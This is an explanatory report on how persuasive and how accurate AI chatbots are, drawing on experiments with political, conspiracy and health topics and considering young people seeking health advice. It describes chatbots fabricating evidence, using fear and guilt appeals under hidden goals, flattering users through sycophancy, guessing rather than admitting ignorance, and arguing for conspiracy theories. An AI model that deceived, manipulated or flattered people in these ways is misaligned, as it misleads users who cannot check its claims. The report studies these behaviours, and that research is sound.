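# Persuasiveness and Accuracy of AI Chatbots, and What They Mean for Young People Seeking Health Advice

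## What do persuasiveness and accuracy mean for a chatbot?

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. People ask them for help with homework, work and relationships, and more and more people, including teenagers, ask about their health. Researchers study both the persuasiveness and the accuracy of the replies. Persuasiveness is how much a reply changes what the reader believes, and accuracy is how much of the reply is true. Experiments on adults suggest that a reply can be persuasive without being accurate, which would matter most to a reader who cannot easily check it.

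### How a chatbot produces text

Every chatbot runs on a language model, which is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build language models in stages. During pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. Most language models are trained at this stage to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in a suitable style, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

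Post-training teaches a language model to behave like a chatbot. Developers train the model to imitate sample conversations, then reward the replies they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward may depend on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Often a second model, called a reward model, scores the replies. Whoever trains it chooses what it scores, for example how much people like a reply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's belief. The company then builds the finished chatbot model into a product with a chat window, filters and usually web search.

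This process does not guarantee that a model's statements are true. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

Their explanation starts with pre-training. Spelling follows patterns, and many examples are enough for a model to learn them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a birthday that appears once in the training text, or never, leaves the model with little more than the general form of a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text was true. A more general result lies behind this. Suppose someone used the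 model to sort plausible statements, half of them true and half false, into valid and invalid. Then, leaving aside two correction terms that are often small,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

A model that misclassifies 10% of such statements will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes on the subject. Writing is harder than classifying because the model must, in effect, judge every sentence it could write.

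Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a person's birthday at random, for example, earns the point about one time in 365, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer.

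A reader cannot easily spot such a guess from its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five freely downloadable models, asking each question once in full and once with a key name missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no "I think", "might" or similar hedge. Most were stated plainly rather than emphatically. Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but they help only slightly. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by hedges alone would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers asked for concise answers and kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, so the raw error rates are a poor guide to the best current chatbots.

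### Measuring a change in belief

The persuasive effect is the average change in stated belief that a message or conversation causes, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it with 76,977 people in the UK, all aged 18 or over. Each participant rated their agreement with statements expressing a political opinion, then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model that had instructions to argue for a set position, then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because chance decided who went into which group, the researchers could subtract one average from the other:

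persuasive effect = average final rating after the conversation − average final rating in the control group.

In an invented example, both groups start at 40, the conversation group finishes at 52 and the control group finishes at 43. The conversation group's ratings rose by 12 points, but the effect is 9 points because the control group's ratings rose by 3 without any argument.

In the UK experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points, which could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that a minority changed sides. This average is based on what people said minutes after the chat. When the researchers went back a month later to participants who had talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

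How persuasive a chatbot appears in a study depends partly on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the argument's full effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave theirs a set of information cards that already favoured one side. Their figures therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test. In their health task, one version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did, but that does not mean the chatbot had no influence.

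For the same reason, ranking persuasive effects is nearly useless unless the studies have matching designs. Bengio and colleagues list, among others, a 12-point shift on policy issues and a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories. They also list a 40-point rise in the rate of errors people made on a task that an AI was sabotaging, which is a change in performance rather than belief.

### Measuring accuracy

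To measure accuracy, researchers first extract the fact-checkable claims, which are statements that someone can check against evidence. The number of these claims in a conversation is called the claim density. For the UK political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. A second model with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate.

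Because one AI may not be a reliable judge of another, the researchers also hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 of the messages. The human and machine accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement on which messages were better and which worse. This supports using the machine scores to compare chatbots, but the 81% figure could still be too high, because a rater can rank every message correctly and still score them all too generously. The method also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date. A reply can also score 100% while leaving out a warning the reader needed.

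Other researchers mark the whole answer right or wrong against an answer key. The simplest design for health questions is the audit, in which experts grade chatbots' answers to a fixed list of questions without testing what users come to believe. In whole-answer marking, the error rate can depend on how researchers count replies that decline to answer. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key name from their questions, the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, but the error rate among the questions that the models answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The results differ because the models responded to about a third of the incomplete questions with a request for clarification or a refusal, and only the second calculation leaves those out.

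Persuasive effect and accuracy both look like percentages, but they have different units. Persuasive effect is how far a chatbot moves belief on a scale, and accuracy is the share of its claims that are correct. If a chatbot moves belief by 9 points and gets 81% of its claims right, calling it "more accurate than persuasive" or "more persuasive than accurate" has no literal meaning.

Researchers can change a chatbot's instructions or training and see whether its persuasiveness and accuracy move together. In the UK political experiments, the changes that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. Researchers can also test whether people accept true answers more readily than false ones. A result on one test does not settle the other, because a chatbot could become less accurate while its readers still rejected the false claims.

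### Misplaced trust

Misplaced trust is believing an answer more strongly than its chance of being right warrants. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot 100 questions and accepts 90 of the answers, but only 60 of the 100 are right. The reader has then accepted between 30 and 40 wrong answers, depending on how many of the 10 rejected answers were wrong.

| Reader | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
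|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90, rejects only wrong answers | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts 90, cannot tell right from wrong | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Accepts 90, rejects only right answers | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts 60, cannot tell right from wrong | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

The reader in the bottom row accepts exactly as many answers as are right, and so trusts the chatbot the correct amount overall, yet still makes 48 mistakes, half of them false beliefs and half good answers rejected. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the standard terms, which are over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance for rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance for telling the two kinds of advice apart and acting on the difference. General scepticism reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and only an ability to tell good answers from bad reduces both.

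People may have little ability to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one when nobody tells them whether their answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant far more than the unreliable one (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so the gap doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. However, the questions were hard. Students in a trial run got only 47% right when choosing between two options, and people who knew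 the subject might well have done better.

### Three ways a chatbot can move belief

In most of the experiments, the chatbot has instructions to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, the US and India with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. For the health task, they invented pairs of food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects and the other milder. A chatbot told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, reversed people's preferences more often than either the cards or a chatbot that had the same goal without those instructions. It did not reliably change whether they would give up bonus money for a trial of the product. The researchers separate manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can examine, but before-and-after ratings don't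 distinguish between the two.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling people that the chatbot was there to persuade them cut the shift in their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3.

A chatbot can also persuade people while answering an ordinary question. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 participants mock search pages on debated health issues. Some pages carried an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), a small shift. The researchers chose the slant and there was no conversation, so the experiment tested the effect of a one-sided answer but did not measure how often real answers are one-sided.

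*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that combined instructed persuasion with everyday use. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to use laboratory effects to predict how daily chatbot use changes people's views. The result is a weaker guide to health questions, where the user raises the subject and wants an answer.

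Finally, a chatbot may reinforce what the user already thinks. The usual cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that an unmodified chatbot made adults aged 18 to 82 more confident in their guesses in a number puzzle without bringing them closer to the solution. The standard persuasive effect can be zero even when beliefs have strengthened. If people who start at 70 move to 80, and an equal number who start at 30 move to 20, the average stays at 50 although everyone has become more certain. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting strengthened and reversed beliefs separately.

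### Young users

The term "young users" covers minors under 18 and young adults up to about 21, but the persuasion experiments mostly recruit adults. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 UK studies included nobody under 18, and their main averages combine 18-year-olds with all older participants. The participants in Batista and Griffiths's puzzle were 43 on average. The closest sample is the 123 undergraduates in the first of Jones and colleagues' four experiments, but their mean age was 21.6 and they were all at university. We can't assume that a 9-point effect among British adults would be the same for a 15-year-old, who might be easier or harder to persuade.

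## Does making a chatbot more persuasive make it less accurate?

In the largest set of experiments so far, making a chatbot more persuasive usually made it less accurate, but not always. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the instructions and training of chatbots that argued with British adults about politics. In the versions that changed people's opinions most, a larger share of the chatbot's claims tended to be false. But when the researchers trained models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and one training method improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness.

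### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The three UK studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare, immigration and tax. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the chatbot, which let them estimate the effect of most features.

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its pre-training. Across all the models, those with ten times as much computation had a persuasive effect about 1.6 points larger. Companies post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which muddles this comparison. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, the same tenfold difference went with a gain of 1.8 points.

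Among the companies' own finished models, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two are probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, slightly less than the gain from this change in post-training.

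Every chatbot had instructions to persuade, but Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. The basic version told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

- give plenty of facts and evidence
- draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- tell stories
- point out that other people agree
- appeal to the user's moral values (moral reframing)
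- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all of these.

The information strategy, which relied on facts, was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other strategy added more than 1.4 points to the basic instruction's effect. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than using no strategy. They might still work well for human persuaders, since people may not believe that a chatbot is listening to them.

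Personalisation, which many people fear most, made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In later studies, they also used details such as age, gender and political party to train the models or to choose between replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

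The reward model was more effective, at least on open models. To build it, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far that person's opinion had moved. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these records to predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. Each time a new participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the third study). The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the top score.

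This selection added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models made by Meta. The smaller Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without a large computing budget could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

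The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. They used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. The resulting gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

### How much does claim density explain?

With the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across the eight strategies, more claims per conversation went with a larger persuasive effect (a correlation of 0.77), and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies, and its plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of every version of the chatbot, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion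 between versions, and 75% among the commercial models. These percentages don't explain why some people are easier to persuade than others.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which chatbots were more persuasive than skilled humans. The volume of information also seems to explain much of the chatbots' lead there.

But claim density can't be the whole explanation. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have raised the persuasive effect by about 0.35 points, but the actual rise was 2.3 points. Unless those extra claims were unusually effective, the reward model was mostly selecting for something else.

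Participants' sense of how much they had learned also correlated with persuasion, so it is hard to tell whether readers are responding to particular facts or to a general feeling that the chatbot knows a lot.

### What happened to accuracy

The information strategy lowered accuracy most clearly in the most persuasive models. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. Because GPT-4.5's accuracy with the information strategy differed by 16 points between those two studies, comparisons within a study are more reliable than the absolute levels.

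| Change to the chatbot | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same post-training | +1.8 points | Higher |
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Information strategy | +2.3 points (average of all models) | −16 points (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Reward model on Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
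| Supervised fine-tuning on Llama | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

The size of the loss varies widely. The reward model raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2, while the GPT-4o update lost much more accuracy for each point of persuasion gained. That update is probably the most relevant result for ordinary users, because OpenAI, rather than the researchers, changed the post-training of a general-purpose model. The new version was more persuasive and less accurate when told to argue a case.

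To see what happens when someone uses every lever at once, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model expected to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, strategy, training and personalisation. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots in this group made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying gives a rough number of false claims per conversation:

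most persuasive setup: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

average setup: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The version accepted by the journal *Science* has slightly different figures: 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them false, or about 6.8 false claims. The average of 16% is below the 19% for all claims pooled, probably because pooling gives more weight to the conversations with the most claims.

True claims also increased, from about 4.7 to 15.5. Someone who talked to the most persuasive setup would have read about three times as many true claims as usual and seven times as many false ones. It is unclear whether that person ended up better or worse informed, because the main outcome was opinion on a policy, and people can change their opinions for good or bad reasons.

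All these accuracy figures depend on the language model that graded the claims. Its scores agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers, and machine and human counts of the claims matched closely (a correlation of 0.87). However, the messages in that check all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it does not show how well the grader handled the newer models, whose accuracy fell most. If the newer models' long lists of facts included more obscure ones, the grader may have failed to find a source for some true claims and marked them down, but it would have to do this often to produce a 16-point fall.

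### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Accuracy may have fallen as persuasion rose because the models were making more claims, and a model that has to supply 25 facts will get more of them wrong. Another possible explanation is that false claims are more convincing, since a model that invents its evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs. The evidence favours the first explanation, though some of it is weaker than it first appears.

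In the most direct test, the larger Llama model received a version of the information strategy with an instruction to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy: the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, or one more false claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each. With so few extra false claims, the test could easily have missed an effect of inaccuracy on persuasion.

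In a second analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims predicted persuasion across all versions of the chatbot, after accounting for the total number of claims. If false claims were especially persuasive, a version with 6 false claims out of 20 should persuade people more than one with 3 out of 20. They found no sign of this in any of the three studies. This evidence is broader, but the versions that made more claims usually made more false ones too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

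The result for supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. The fine-tuning removed some of the false claims, and the chatbots stayed just as persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

The share of false claims rose along with their number, so the greater volume of claims doesn't fully explain the increase. As a rough illustration, suppose the March 2025 version of GPT-4o makes 25 claims under the information strategy and 10 otherwise. At 62% accuracy, about 9.5 of the 25 are false, and at 78%, about 2.2 of the 10 are false. The extra 15 claims therefore include about 7 false ones, or nearly half. One plausible reason is that a model uses well-known facts first and then has to turn to rarer ones, where it is more likely to guess, as it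 does with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example. If so, a chatbot with enough reliable facts to draw on could make fewer mistakes and still keep most of its persuasive power.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on potential voters in four experiments, which covered the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. In the US presidential experiment, the chatbot moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Across the experiments, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

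Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect was larger for people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and larger in conversations about policy than in those about personality. That fits the UK results, since there are more factual claims to make about policy.

The chatbots made false claims despite explicit instructions to be truthful. Lin and colleagues found more inaccuracies from the models that argued for right-wing candidates. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Vargiu and Nai's suggestion that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Lin and colleagues' result differs from the trade-off in the UK experiments. It shows that a chatbot's accuracy can depend on which side it defends, even when its instructions are otherwise the same, but it does not show that the less accurate side was more persuasive.

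Lin and colleagues also told a chatbot to persuade without making any factual claims, and it became substantially less persuasive. *Political Persuasion by Artificial Intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) treats this as the inverse of the UK finding that facts help. But a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. A chatbot that can't mention any facts about a candidate's tax plan will probably sound evasive, and people may be reacting to that.

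### Newer models

The objection comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), whose results make the role of information less certain. Chen, Kalla and Le recruited 19,145 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays adults to take part in studies, and tested seven models on two US issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants without legal status. They reused the information strategy from the UK experiments word for word and found that, averaged over the models, it was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade.

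Results varied widely around the average. The second of the two experiments, in November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. The researchers counted how many participants took the chatbot's side afterwards and compared that with a control group, so their figures are on a different scale from the UK ones.

| Model | Extra people on the chatbot's side per 100, plain instruction | Same, information strategy |
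|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 16 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 14 |

The drop for GPT-5 is the most striking of these, and GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the first experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as contacting a state representative, and shifted less where it rebutted the user. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest an action because the user has already started to agree, or rebut the user more because they still disagree.

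The link between claim density and persuasion is well supported for models from early 2025 but open to doubt for later ones. Newer models may give enough evidence without being told to, so asking for more could just make them tedious. The ratings also captured how prominent the evidence was, which is not the same as the number of claims. Chen and colleagues studied persuasion rather than accuracy, so their results don't show whether later models still lose accuracy when they become more persuasive. The companies have since replaced these models too, so figures such as 62% don't measure the accuracy of current chatbots.

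### What this means for ordinary use

Most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't asked it to change their mind. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how chatbots respond in these conversations. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. They simulated both sides of each conversation, giving the users 15 styles of reply, such as venting, arguing or asking for advice. Five chatbots answered with no instruction to persuade.

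Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, but the list of techniques was very broad. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the replies. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is also appealing to logic. Encouragement stood out in the mental health conversations, appearing in 53% of replies there, compared with about 20% overall.

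The researchers also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63% contained a persuasive technique, and 23% appealed to logic. People relied on negative emotion and personal experience more than the chatbots did. Chatbots therefore seem to reason and cite evidence by default, which is close to the style that worked best in the UK experiments. But the audit used simulated users, who had no beliefs to change, and the researchers did not assess whether the claims were true.

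*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an eight-week experiment that measured whether a secretly persuasive chatbot changed the beliefs of registered voters from three US states. The effect was very small, but not because the models were unpersuasive. When the same two models argued openly in a separate test, they shifted opinions on universal basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

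One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40% of the people who had the persuasive version, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But this doesn't fully explain the difference. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument raises the estimated effect from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations, still far below the 0.36 for one open conversation with people from the same sample. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

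Users of the persuasive version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world.

Health questions give a chatbot more opportunity to persuade than these political conversations did. Someone who asks about a symptom has chosen the subject and will probably read several paragraphs about it, so the chatbot can address it immediately and at length. But it normally has no side to argue. Every accuracy figure from the UK experiments comes from a chatbot instructed to persuade people, and one that is just trying to answer a question may well make fewer mistakes. The GPT-4o update is the most directly relevant risk, because a change in general post-training made the model both more persuasive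 and less accurate. A user who saw only the fuller, more confident list of facts would have had little reason to suspect that more of them were wrong.

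## Are false claims from a chatbot less convincing than true ones?

Many people hope that truth has an advantage in an argument, and Jones and colleagues cite the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in support. On this view, people are not gullible. They find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, and a true position usually has better evidence behind it. Someone defending a falsehood is also more likely to slip into a contradiction that the listener can catch. If so, chatbots that argue for every side would still tend to move people towards the truth.

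Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also describe the opposite possibility. A persuader who invents evidence may do as well as an honest one, or better, because readers rarely stop mid-conversation to check statements that look like facts.

Falsehoods from a chatbot might be less convincing as single claims or as whole conclusions. These are separate possibilities because a chatbot can defend a true conclusion with some false claims, or lead people to a false conclusion using only true ones. In experiments, adults were poor at noticing false claims. They resisted false conclusions better, but mainly when they already knew the right answer.

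### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants aged 18 or over. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments were about UK policies, and the chatbots used the information strategy from the 2025 experiments.

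| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

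The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching did not clearly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, a chatbot raising money for Save the Children collected 14.7 pence more of each participant's £1 bonus than professional canvassers did.

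A normal chatbot reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a chatbot to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points) and made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to more than two a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections.

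### Did people notice the false claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-check like the one in the 2025 study, then compared 13 sets of conversations from the first two experiments. Each set had a different kind of human persuader or version of the chatbot. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the sets (an R-squared of 0.89). Counting only the accurate claims lowered the figure to 75%. If people had been discounting the false claims, the count of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

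With only 13 sets to compare, the gap between 89% and 75% is uncertain, but other results from the same study are consistent with it. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The question was about lying, so someone who spotted an honest mistake might not have reported it. But participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

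Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Since participants could hardly tell the difference, how much false information they received depended mainly on which chatbot they happened to get. This variation in accuracy also makes the study more informative than the 2025 test by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling a chatbot to fabricate information barely changed its accuracy. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a false claim.

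Most of the persuasion had worn off when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance. The follow-up measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether people had forgotten the false claims.

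### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A policy opinion is seldom just true or false, so the UK experiments can't show whether a false conclusion is harder to argue for. Costello and colleagues tested this question with conspiracy theories, which claim that a group secretly arranged some event. They recruited 3,996 US adults, whose average age was between 46 and 59 depending on the experiment. People named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it.

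An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always defending a falsehood. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed both chatbots to invent evidence. The experiments had no control group, so the figures below are changes in belief from before to after the conversation. In earlier studies with this design, people who talked to a chatbot about something else hardly changed their belief.

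| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 40.7% |
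| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one, and the small differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Among the newer models, Claude was better at promoting theories than debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking.

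In the first experiment, the chatbot arguing the false side got higher ratings than the debunking chatbot for the strength of its arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and for how much new information it gave. Trust in AI also rose slightly more among people who heard the false side. One reason may be that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the debunking chatbot scored higher on these ratings, and the researchers do not explain the reversal. People's ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to which chatbot was telling the truth.

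After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than they were at the start. But this was close to the best possible correction, because it came within minutes, covered everything the first chatbot had said and followed an admission that the chatbot had probably misled them. A person who reads a false answer at home gets no such admission or rebuttal.

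### Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4o an extra instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, it raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Debunking worked about as well as before.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot sometimes would not do the job. In 14.8% of the conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. This gives a rough estimate of how well it did in the other 85.2%:

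0.852 × change when it argued for the theory + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

change when it argued for the theory ≈ 7.8 points

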